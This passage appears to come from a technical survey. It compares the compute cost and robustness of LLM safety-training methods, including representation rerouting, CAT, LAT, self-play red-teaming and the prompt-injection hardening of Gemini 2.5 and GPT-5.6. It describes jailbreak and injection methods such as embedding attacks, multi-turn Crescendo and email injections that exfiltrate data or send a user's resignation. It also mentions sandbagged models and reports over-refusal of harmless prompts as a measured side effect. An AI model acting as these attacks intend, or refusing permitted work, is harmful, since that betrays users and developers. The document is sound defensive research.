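The third row is possible because the loss does not depend on anything above layer 20. Skipping the last 11 of the 32 layers saves about as much compute as running the frozen original model adds. Rerouting also needs little more memory than LoRA fine-tuning, since the same weights serve as the original model when the adapters are switched off.

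Rerouting takes an eighth of CAT's compute per harmful text, but over a whole run, most of the saving comes from using fewer texts rather than from skipping the attack search. CAT attacks only one example in eight, so it averages 9.5*NT* per example, 1.6 times rerouting's 6*NT*. CAT's main runs process 49,920 examples. Rerouting runs for 150 updates with a batch size of 16, which comes to 4,800 texts if each batch contains 16 from each set. With texts of equal length, CAT's run takes about 16 times as many FLOPs as rerouting's.

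A short CAT run is not much slower than representation rerouting. Fu and Wang's CAT runs took 13 to 17 minutes on models of similar size, though perhaps on different hardware.

The CAT run that Dékány and colleagues measured took 40 times as many GPU-hours as rerouting, and the original R2D2 run took 384 times as many. At their price for a smaller A100, a rerouting run costs about 50 cents. The reported time is plausible, because with 512 tokens per text the run would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs, which would take six minutes at the GPU's rated peak.

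### Preparing the data and choosing the settings

Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and replies in many categories. To keep the HarmBench test fair, they removed any that closely resembled its requests. If the model generating the texts is as large as the one being trained, generating 2,400 of them takes about a sixth as much arithmetic as the training run. Generating the discarded texts adds to this.

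Choosing what goes into the set takes little compute, but it has to be done carefully. A model with good refusal training rarely enters a harmful state when given a harmful request, so there is little to reroute. Zou and colleagues solved this by including harmful replies without the requests that led to them. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

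Zou and colleagues did use attacks in tuning. They chose the settings by testing models on ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench, so the search for those prompts was already done. They also tried other losses. Two that push activations towards a random direction failed to train on Llama-3-8B, and a third worked but left an average ASR of 9.7%.

A single GCG search takes 20 minutes, as long as the whole rerouting run, so running one search for each of HarmBench's 240 standard and contextual requests would take 80 GPU-hours. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2,000 GPU-hours for the training and experiments behind a successor to rerouting, enough for 6,000 rerouting runs.

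### Results in the original tests

Zou and colleagues tested the models with plain harmful requests and nine attacks. AutoDAN and TAP-Transfer generate jailbreak prompts automatically. The last two attacks change the embeddings or the activations directly, which requires access to the weights. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
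|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
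| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Activation attack | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| **Average** | **76.7** | **31.7** | **9.8** | **38.1** | **3.8** |

Rerouting lowered the average from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, while general benchmark scores fell by less than 1%. R2D2 was better only against GCG, which it trains on, and against translated requests. The comparison is not quite fair to R2D2, which had a different starting point and different training data. Zou and colleagues did not run adversarial training on their own harmful set, which would have separated the effect of the data from that of the loss.

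The method also worked outside text chat. On a model that reads images, it cut the success rate of PGD attacks on the image from 91% to 14.3%. When Zou and colleagues forced Llama-3-8B to start its response with a call to a software tool, the model carried out 82% of harmful requests before rerouting and 14% afterwards.

### Stronger attacks on a single prompt

The embedding result was the first to be overturned, when Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the attack with a different optimiser and starting point in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. The attack's success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral-7B and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3-8B, with no extra compute. When they also sampled 20 replies per request during the attack and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, the rate was 100% on both models.

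This attack puts no limit on the size of the perturbation, and it also succeeded every time against three models without rerouting. Its results therefore show that the original figures were too low, but not which defences are better. Both teams consider embedding attacks unrealistically strong for models with private weights, but anyone can run them on a model with public weights. Zou and colleagues released their code and models and helped Schwinn and Geisler with the new evaluation.

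Attacks on the text took longer to succeed. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, got past the rerouted Llama model by changing the opening words that the attack tries to make it produce. A commenter objected that they had chosen the words and tested them on the same single request. Thompson and Sklar replied that only their fourth choice of words had been needed, and they still called rerouting "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

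Geisler and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced GCG's fixed target reply with an objective that adapts to the replies the model gives. On the rerouted Llama model, GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 23%, and reached 50% on a subset of the requests. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the model often began to stutter later in its answer. Simko and colleagues describe such answers as mostly unusable, even when an automatic judge classifies them as harmful.

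The strongest result comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks. The attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against the rerouted model, and the researchers checked the successes by hand. They did not tightly limit the attacker's compute, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all.

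### Attacks spread over a conversation

Zou and colleagues focused on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one prompt. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, and gave each up to 30 minutes per request. All the defended models in the table started from Llama-3-8B. DeRTa trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. Cygnet is a stronger model from Zou and colleagues that combines rerouting with other methods.

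| | Any of six automated attacks | Human red-teamers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | not tested | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

In Li and colleagues' tests, rerouting resisted attacks best of the four defences, but people still got harmful answers to more than half the requests. Cygnet did worse than plain rerouting in these tests, although its average attack success rate in Zou and colleagues' tests was only 0.8%.

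Multi-turn attacks on a rerouted model can also succeed without a person running them. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards a harmful one. An automatic judge scored 54.2% of the attempts on the rerouted Llama model as successful, only slightly lower than the rate for the original. The judge did not always agree with the researchers, so the figure is approximate.

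To find the reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the rerouted model's activations on the harmful set from its activations on the retain set. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples. They applied it to the final, harmful replies from five successful Crescendo conversations. It usually labelled far more of the reply as harmful when the model's context held only the last question than when it held the full conversation. The same words produce harmless-looking activations when they follow an innocent conversation, so the circuit breaker does not trigger.

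Adding conversations to the harmful set closes much of this gap. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rerouted Llama-3-8B with harmful multi-turn dialogues. Crescendo's success rate fell from 34% on the original model to 10%, and the success rate of ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, fell from 58.5% to 16.5%. The rerouted model also refused more harmless requests, a problem that Thompson and Sklar had found with ordinary rerouting. Lu and colleagues' own method adds a loss that separates the activations of harmful text from those of harmless text on similar topics. It gave the same protection against these two attacks with fewer needless refusals.

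### An efficient method with limited coverage

Rerouting uses compute efficiently, but its protection depends heavily on the harmful training set. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm and found that each model best resisted its own category and similar ones. Training on broad categories carried over better than training on narrow ones.

Other methods that use the same data sometimes protect a model nearly as well as rerouting. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the original model's activations and stopped the answer whenever the classifier flagged a token. Over five tests, the average ASR was 6.8% on Llama-3-8B and 14.3% on Mistral-7B, compared with 3.1% and 11.2% for rerouting. Preparing the classifier takes only one forward pass per text, but the classifier might do worse against an attacker who targets it. Lu and colleagues found that ordinary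 refusal training on multi-turn dialogues protected Llama-3-8B about as well as rerouting did. On Mistral-7B, refusal training did clearly worse, and ActorAttack succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 15% for rerouting.

Some evidence suggests that rerouting changes a model more deeply than other fine-tuning does. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. One intervention restored 99% of the hidden performance in an ordinary locked model but none in a rerouted model, where further fine-tuning restored at most 19%. On another team's rerouted model, the same intervention restored 97% by a simple measure, but the written answers were often incoherent.

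Nasr and colleagues argue that only attacks optimised inside the training loop have produced meaningful robustness. They group rerouting with defences that train on existing attacks, which is inaccurate because its harmful set needs no attack prompts. Their argument still applies to rerouting, since its training does not search for harmful states that the data missed. But their experiments give little evidence that adding an attack search would protect more broadly. They did not test CAT, LAT or MixAT, and they fully bypassed a prompt-injection detector whose training included such a search. LAT also uses one, and it did worse than rerouting against human attackers in Li and colleagues' experiment.

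Later versions of rerouting differ in whether they include an attack in training. RepBend, introduced in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025), still compares a frozen model with an adapted one and does not search for attacks. It pushes harmful activations further from their old positions and makes them resemble one another, so that the model refuses consistently. Yousefpour and colleagues report that RepBend reduces ASR by up to 95%, but Simko and colleagues warn that the distance from the old positions can grow without limit and that training needs careful stopping rules.

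Simko and colleagues' own method adds a small attack network at a randomly chosen layer, trains it to produce harmful replies, and retrains it periodically as the defended model changes. The attack network and a new loss together lowered the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama-3-8B to 5%, from 29% for earlier methods of this kind, and the success rate of Geisler and colleagues' text attack to 0%, from 14%. The new loss may account for part of the gain. If the attack network accounts for the rest, a search finds harmful states that a fixed dataset misses, and a developer who wants protection against them has to do some of the computation that rerouting avoids.

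## Automated red-teaming loops in research and in deployed models

Developers increasingly use one language model to find weaknesses in another. In an automated red-teaming loop, an attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, a judge model scores the answers, and the prompts that worked become training data for the target. The cycle repeats against the updated target. SecPO's search for prompt injections works this way. The loop can find attacks without gradients from the target, and the attacks are ordinary readable text. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both described using such loops to train models they deployed.

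### The cost of one round

The cost of a round follows from the earlier FLOP rules: 2*N* per token processed and 6*N* per token trained on. Suppose a developer wants *M* successful attacks from a round, and a share *p* of the attempts succeed. The round then takes

$$C = \frac{M}{p}\cdot 2\big(N_{\text{att}}T_{\text{att}} + N_{\text{tar}}T_{\text{tar}} + N_{\text{jud}}T_{\text{jud}}\big) + 6N_{\text{att}}U_{\text{att}} + 6N_{\text{tar}}U_{\text{tar}}$$

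Each *T* is the number of tokens that the attacker, target or judge reads and writes in one attempt. Each *U* is the number of tokens that the attacker or target trains on in the round. If the developer rents the judge from another company, a fee replaces the judge's term.

Suppose the attacker, target and judge each have eight billion parameters. The attacker reads 500 tokens of instructions and writes a 500-token prompt, and the target answers with another 500 tokens. These prompt and answer lengths are close to the limits used in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The judge processes 2,000 tokens, including its scoring instructions. The developer collects 1,000 successful attacks, trains the attacker on them, and trains the target on them along with 1,000 harmless conversations. Each training example is 1,000 tokens long.

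One attempt then takes 6.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs, and the weight updates take 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The GPU-hours in the table assume an A100 running at a fifth of its rated peak. The last column is the round's compute divided by the compute that plain fine-tuning on the 1,000 successful attacks would need.

| Success rate | Attempts | Share spent on the search | GPU-hours | Relative to plain fine-tuning |
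|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 47% | 1.2 | 5.7 times |
| 10% | 10,000 | 82% | 3.5 | 16 times |
| 1% | 100,000 | 98% | 29 | 140 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 286 | 1,300 times |

Training makes the target more robust, so the success rate falls and each new example takes more compute to find. At a success rate of 20%, finding an example takes as much arithmetic as CAT's ten attack steps on a text of the same length. Below about 0.16%, it takes more arithmetic than R2D2's five GCG iterations.

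A better attacker can offset some of this. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B as an attacker against GPT-4.1. Before training, it often refused to take part and succeeded on 0.5% of HarmBench requests. After 200 training steps, it succeeded on 71%. At one attempt per request, the average number of attempts per success fell from 200 to 1.4. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that had its refusals removed but was not trained to attack succeeded on only 14% of the same requests.

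### One set of attacks, or a new set each round

The simplest design runs the search once. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), researchers generated 1,500 varied prompts in 15 collections, all aimed at Llama 2 7B Chat, and fine-tuned the model on them. The model became much more robust, but its helpfulness fell by 0.5%. The researchers attributed the drop to training only on attack prompts. They expected further rounds of attack and fine-tuning to make the model more robust.

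*MART* (2023) had already used repeated rounds of attack and training. In each round, an attacker model wrote new prompts for the current version of the target model, which was then trained to answer them safely. After several rounds, the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by 84.7% according to a reward model (a model that scores answers), but by only 53.7% according to human raters. Reported helpfulness did not fall.

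The gap between the two figures suggests that the formula leaves out the cost of human review. A target model can learn to score well on an automatic judge's evaluations without becoming as safe as its scores imply, so a developer also has to pay people to check the answers.

Later rounds can take up most of the compute. Under the assumptions of the worked example, three rounds with success rates of 50%, 10% and 1% would take 34 GPU-hours, with 86% of that spent on the last round. Stopping after two rounds would save that compute but leave the target untrained on the attacks that are hardest to find.

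### One model that plays both sides

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train the attacker and the defender at the same time. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a score, and updates its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A single model plays both roles:

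1. The model, as attacker, rewrites half of the prompts in the batch to make them harder to handle. The other half stay as they are.
2. The same model, as defender, answers all of them.
3. A separate judge with seven billion parameters decides whether each prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. The attacker gains what the defender loses, and both roles update the same weights.

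Half of the original prompts are harmless. The attacker disguises some of these as harmful requests and wins if the defender refuses, so the defender cannot succeed by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt still produced a harmful answer, the attacker could use it every time, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium. They do not prove that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safely" means only that the judge rates the answer as safe.

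The comparison run uses reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, with no attacker. Self-play adds 50% more training samples because the attacker's rewritten prompts are also used for training. The next table converts the reported running times on four H200s into GPU-hours and gives the success rates of two sets of jailbreak prompts written in advance. Runs marked "Chat data" also trained on ordinary conversations to protect the quality of the model's answers.

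| | GPU-hours | WildJailbreak | HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Original model | 0 | 67.5% | 25.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 7.4 | 34.5% | 13.9% |
| Self-play | 10.9 | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| Fixed prompts and chat data | 14.4 | 25.9% | 13.7% |
| Self-play and chat data | 14.2 | 21.4% | 14.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Original model | 0 | 86.4% | 27.8% |
| Fixed prompts | 6.2 | 59.4% | 13.2% |
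| Self-play | 8.9 | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Fixed prompts and chat data | 10.4 | 56.6% | 15.9% |
| Self-play and chat data | 11.9 | 48.9% | 16.1% |

Without chat data, self-play took 44% to 47% longer than training on fixed prompts and roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. With chat data, which Liu and colleagues include in their recommended version, most of that advantage disappeared, and on the HarmBench attacks all of it did. WildJailbreak is also the easier test for this method because the training prompts come from other parts of the same dataset.

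Liu and colleagues emphasise that the two Llama runs took almost the same time with chat data. Oddly, adding that data lengthened the fixed-prompt run by 105 minutes but the self-play run by only 50. On Qwen, self-play with chat data still took 15% longer than the fixed-prompt run.

At $5 per H200-hour, the self-play runs cost $45 to $71. MixAT's run on a similar Llama model cost $8.30, but it trained only adapters, while Self-RedTeam updates every weight. Self-play's overhead of 44% to 47% looks small next to LAT's ninefold pass count partly because its baseline, reinforcement learning on fixed prompts, already generates and scores an answer to every prompt.

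On Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam training with chat data had mixed results against new attacks. It cut PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5%, but an attack that spreads the request over several turns still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

Sharing one set of weights saves memory but can waste attempts. Llama-3.1-8B's safety training carried over into the attacker role, so the model refused to write 25% of the attacks. That raises the number of attempts per usable attack by a third. The Qwen models almost never refused.

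### Separate models for attack and defence

Bullwinkel and colleagues use separate attacker and defender models, so the attacker can be larger. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone for up to 200 steps, then trains both for up to 500 more, switching between them every ten steps. The runs used four A100s, and GPT-4.1 scored the outputs, so part of the cost is fees paid to an outside company.

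A low success rate also limits what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. AdvGRPO makes eight attempts at each request and learns from the differences between their scores. With pass-or-fail scores and a success rate of 1%, 92% of the groups of eight would contain no successes and teach the model nothing. AdvGRPO therefore uses graded scores and starts with a trained attacker. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started with an untrained attacker, the average success rate on WildJailbreak after training was 32.1% instead of 21.8%, though the results varied widely between runs.

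The table compares defenders trained from Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame is a 2025 method that also trains two models. DAN is a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
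| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resisted attacks best but refused harmless prompts more often. The Self-RedTeam row, which Bullwinkel and colleagues took from the AdvGame paper, shows the model answering 82.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but Liu and colleagues originally reported 96% for their Qwen2.5-7B model. Differences this large between evaluations make it risky to rank the methods from one table.

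AdvGRPO's weakness on DAN may come from a lack of variety in its attacks. During training, the attacker began presenting nearly every request as research for a novel. Rewarding less predictable wording lowered the attacker's success rate from 83.9% to 73.4% and mostly made superficial changes to the prompts. An attacker like this looks efficient in the cost formula because its success rate is high, but after the early successes, each new one adds little to the defender's training.

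Self-play seems to keep attackers from relying on one tactic. Liu and colleagues sorted about 250 attacks from each of two attackers by tactic. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30%. The AdvGRPO attackers that kept returning to novels had also trained against a fixed defender, GPT-4.1, so training against a changing defender might have kept their attacks more varied.

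### Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5. The attacks are prompt injections in an email or calendar entry, meant to make the model send the user's private information to the attacker.

The team generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to invented private data. Three automated searches then found injections that worked, and another model used these as examples to write many thousands more. To get good training responses, the team added a warning to the prompt, let the model respond, and kept the responses that completed the user's task and ignored the injection. Gemini 2.5 trained on these examples and also went through adversarial training by reinforcement learning.

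Writing variations of successful injections is a way around the falling success rate. In the tests below, a search needed between 540 and about 125,000 queries to find its best injection for Gemini 2.0. The model that wrote variations produced thousands of injections in the number of steps the searches took to produce a handful. An attacker could use these searches to find a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

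Shi and colleagues then ran new searches against the trained model. Its adversarial training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Email** | | |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| **Calendar** | | |
| TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

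The average fell by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, which is a relative reduction of just over half, though Shi and colleagues report it as about 47%. Nearly all the protection against Beam Search, which adds random tokens, carried over to the new tool, but hardly any of the protection against TAP, which writes natural language, carried over.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against old attacks than it did in the new searches. Injections that had worked on Gemini 2.0 92% of the time worked on Gemini 2.5 only 18% of the time. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the new searches.

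In the hardest case, adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information worked better than adversarial training and needed far less compute. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar task was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The warning can also get in the way when users want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

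Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training need not noticeably harm a model's general abilities. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. The score was level with other top models at the time, so an adversarially trained model can be competitive. But they give no score for the same model without adversarial training, so the training's effect on its abilities is unknown. The robustness figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training either, because they compare Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0, and the two differ in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect, for example, that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it easier to attack in natural language.

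### ChatGPT Atlas and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a red-teaming loop for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and let it test each injection in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which outside attackers cannot see. The attacker found, for example, an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

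OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like these and released it to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around the model. The account includes no attack success rates from before and after the update, no test of the agent's ordinary abilities, and no compute figure. If successful attacks became less common, users could not tell whether the training or the other safeguards were responsible.

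A later OpenAI paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), does discuss the scale of the training. OpenAI trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. GPT-Red can query the target several times while it works on an attack, but only the final version of the attack counts for training. This multiplies the compute spent running the target. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red against many different defenders because, in early experiments with just one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tactics.

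Wallace and colleagues say that training GPT-Red took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, and call it the largest safety training run ever documented. They give no GPU-hours or FLOPs. Training an attacker on this scale for only one new model would about double the compute for that stage, not counting the new model's own training on the attacks. Using the attacker for several models would spread its compute across them, though OpenAI has been training stronger attackers with more compute for each successive model since GPT-5.2.

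GPT-5.6 was trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and Wallace and colleagues kept the stronger half for testing. The model resisted 50% to 89% of attacks across tests on the stronger half and on unfamiliar datasets and tasks. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked the model in scenarios from a public competition and succeeded less than 4% of the time. None of the human-written attacks from that competition worked. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in one class that GPT-Red had discovered, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

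These gains are much larger than Gemini 2.5's, but most of the tests use the same attacker as the training. The human attacks were written for earlier models, and Gemini's results show how misleading old attacks can be. A stronger test would use a new attacker, or people with time to adapt to GPT-5.6.

### The missing comparison run

| | Cost information | Robustness compared with | Evidence on ordinary ability |
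|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Queries per attack | Gemini 2.0 | LMArena score |
| ChatGPT Atlas | None | No figures | None |
| GPT-5.6 | Attacker's compute, roughly | Earlier GPT-5 models | No scores in the main text |

To measure how much compute adversarial training adds for a deployed model and how it affects the model, a developer would have to train two versions from the same weights, differing only in whether their training included attacks. The developer would then have to report the compute, the success rate of new attacks and the ordinary test scores for both. Liu and colleagues do much of this for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The three accounts of deployed models each describe one finished product, and two of them compare it with an older one.

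The Gemini and GPT-5.6 tests exclude the protections that surround the model in a real product, so those protections cannot explain the gains. But the gains could still come from anything else that changed between versions, including better general training and a better ability to tell which instructions to trust.

Wallace and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, using a smaller GPT-5 model. In separate runs, they trained it against a fixed attacker, the same attacker with permission to query the defender, and an attacker that kept learning. The model trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This supports spending compute on the attacker, but without knowing how much compute each run used, we can't tell whether the extra robustness was worth it.

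## Capability loss on standard benchmarks

Researchers have published before-and-after scores for small open models, but the accounts of Gemini 2.5, ChatGPT Atlas and GPT-5.6 don't include them. Most of the adversarially trained small models score within four points of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They lose more on open-ended requests, and many refuse half or more of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest. A claim that a method causes almost no loss of capability therefore depends on the tests used, the starting model and how well the researchers tuned the training.

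### Small losses in the developers' own tests

Rerouting has the strongest evidence of a negligible capability loss. The table gives Zou and colleagues' scores before and after rerouting. Papers report MT-Bench scores out of 1, 10 or 100, so all the MT-Bench figures below use a scale of 100.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 76.0 → 75.3 | 80.5 → 80.0 |
| MMLU | 59.1 → 58.9 | 65.6 → 65.0 |
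| ARC-Challenge | 62.3 → 62.4 | 62.0 → 61.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 84.8 → 82.6 | 78.6 → 76.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 66.8 → 67.0 | 51.7 → 51.7 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 76.8 → 77.4 | 75.9 → 76.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 42.9 → 44.1 | 78.6 → 78.5 |
| Average without MT-Bench | 65.4 → 65.4 | 68.8 → 68.3 |

Only the HellaSwag score fell by more than a point. Llama-3-8B's score on a tool-calling test rose from 74.8 to 76.0, and an image-reading model's scores on two tests changed by half a point or less. A prompt telling the models to avoid harm hurt performance more than rerouting did, lowering the tool-calling score to 72.0 and one of the image scores from 79.2 to 75.9.

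Rerouting probably preserves ability so well because its retain loss penalises any change to the model's activations on a retain set of ordinary text. When Zou and colleagues left examples of refusals out of Llama's retain set, the model became more robust but less capable.

Targeted LAT also did little damage when its developers, Sheshadri and colleagues, tested it on Llama 3 8B. They trained each version three times, and the figures after the ± signs are standard errors. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered. GPT-4 wrote these requests in the style of the harmful training prompts.

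| | MMLU | MT-Bench | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 83.9 | 100% |
| Refusal training | 63.9 ± 0.0 | 83.6 ± 0.9 | 100% |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 61.3 ± 0.9 | 82.9 ± 1.3 | 99.8% |

The 2.5-point drop on MMLU is almost three standard errors, so it is probably real, though there were only three runs. The drop on MT-Bench is smaller than one standard error and could be due to chance. Refusal training alone barely lowered scores on any of the three measures, which suggests that the attacks caused the loss on MMLU.

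Llama 2 lost more capability. Its MT-Bench score was 63.3 before training, 63.2 after refusal training, 62.2 when embedding attacks were added, and 58.6 when latent attacks were added as well. The refusal-training score has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the ranking is uncertain. The model answered 97.6% of harmless requests before training and between 93.6% and 96.2% after these three kinds of training.

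The two models were also trained with different methods meant to preserve their ordinary abilities. Llama 2 was trained on sample conversations, while Llama 3's training penalised changes in its predictions on harmless text. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally worked better. They suggest that sample conversations can limit a model's performance if they are worse than what the model would write itself.

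LAT lowered MMLU scores by about as much when Sheshadri and colleagues used it for other purposes. Adding it to training that removes backdoors, which are hidden triggers for harmful behaviour, usually lowered the score by a point or less, although one model lost 2.3 points. Adding it to a method that makes a model forget the Harry Potter books lowered the score by 1.7 points.

Xhonneux and colleagues reported larger losses for CAT and CAPO. They ran the usual benchmarks and also wrote 40 everyday requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful requests. The last column gives the share of the everyday requests that each model answered.

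| | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 69.4 → 67.3 | 71.1 → 68.2 | 81.4 → 73.9 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 69.4 → 67.2 | 71.1 → 71.6 | 81.4 → 75.3 | 97.5% → 90% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 38.9 → 38.3 | 71.4 → 60.5 | 57.6 → 46.4 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 38.9 → 37.5 | 71.4 → 68.8 | 57.6 → 45.8 | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 54.3 → 50.7 | 79.1 → 77.5 | 67.4 → 58.1 | 100% → 100% |
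| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 60.3 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 74.2 | 72.8 → 55.1 | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 43.2 → 43.0 | 66.0 → 65.6 | 62.7 → 60.4 | 97.5% → 95% |

No model lost four or more points on MMLU. On MT-Bench, the loss ranged from 4% of the original score for Llama 2 to 24% for Zephyr-7B. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the models as still having considerable utility, which is fair, but a user would probably notice a drop as large as Zephyr-7B's on MT-Bench.

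### Larger losses in a comparison of methods

Dékány and colleagues ran the same benchmarks on models trained with R2D2, CAT, LAT and their own method, MixAT. They trained most of these models themselves and downloaded the R2D2 model and one of the LAT models. "Paraphrases only" means training on persuasively reworded requests without an embedding attack.

| | ARC-Easy | MMLU | MT-Bench | Everyday requests | XSTest |
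|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr-7B** | 81.0 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 80.1 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 30% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 78.2 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 95% | 50.0% |
| LAT, prediction penalty | 50.3 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 95% | 93.2% |
| LAT, sample conversations | 31.7 | 22.9 | 54.4 | 45% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 82.3 | 56.4 | 54.1 | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 81.4 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 97.5% | 74.0% |
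| **Llama 3 8B** | 79.1 | 60.8 | 73.3 | 100% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 79.7 | 58.0 | 65.7 | 65% | 48.4% |
| LAT, released model | 73.1 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 100% | 63.6% |
| LAT, retrained | 57.9 | 55.9 | 72.2 | 97.5% | 84.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 81.1 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 100% | 84.4% |
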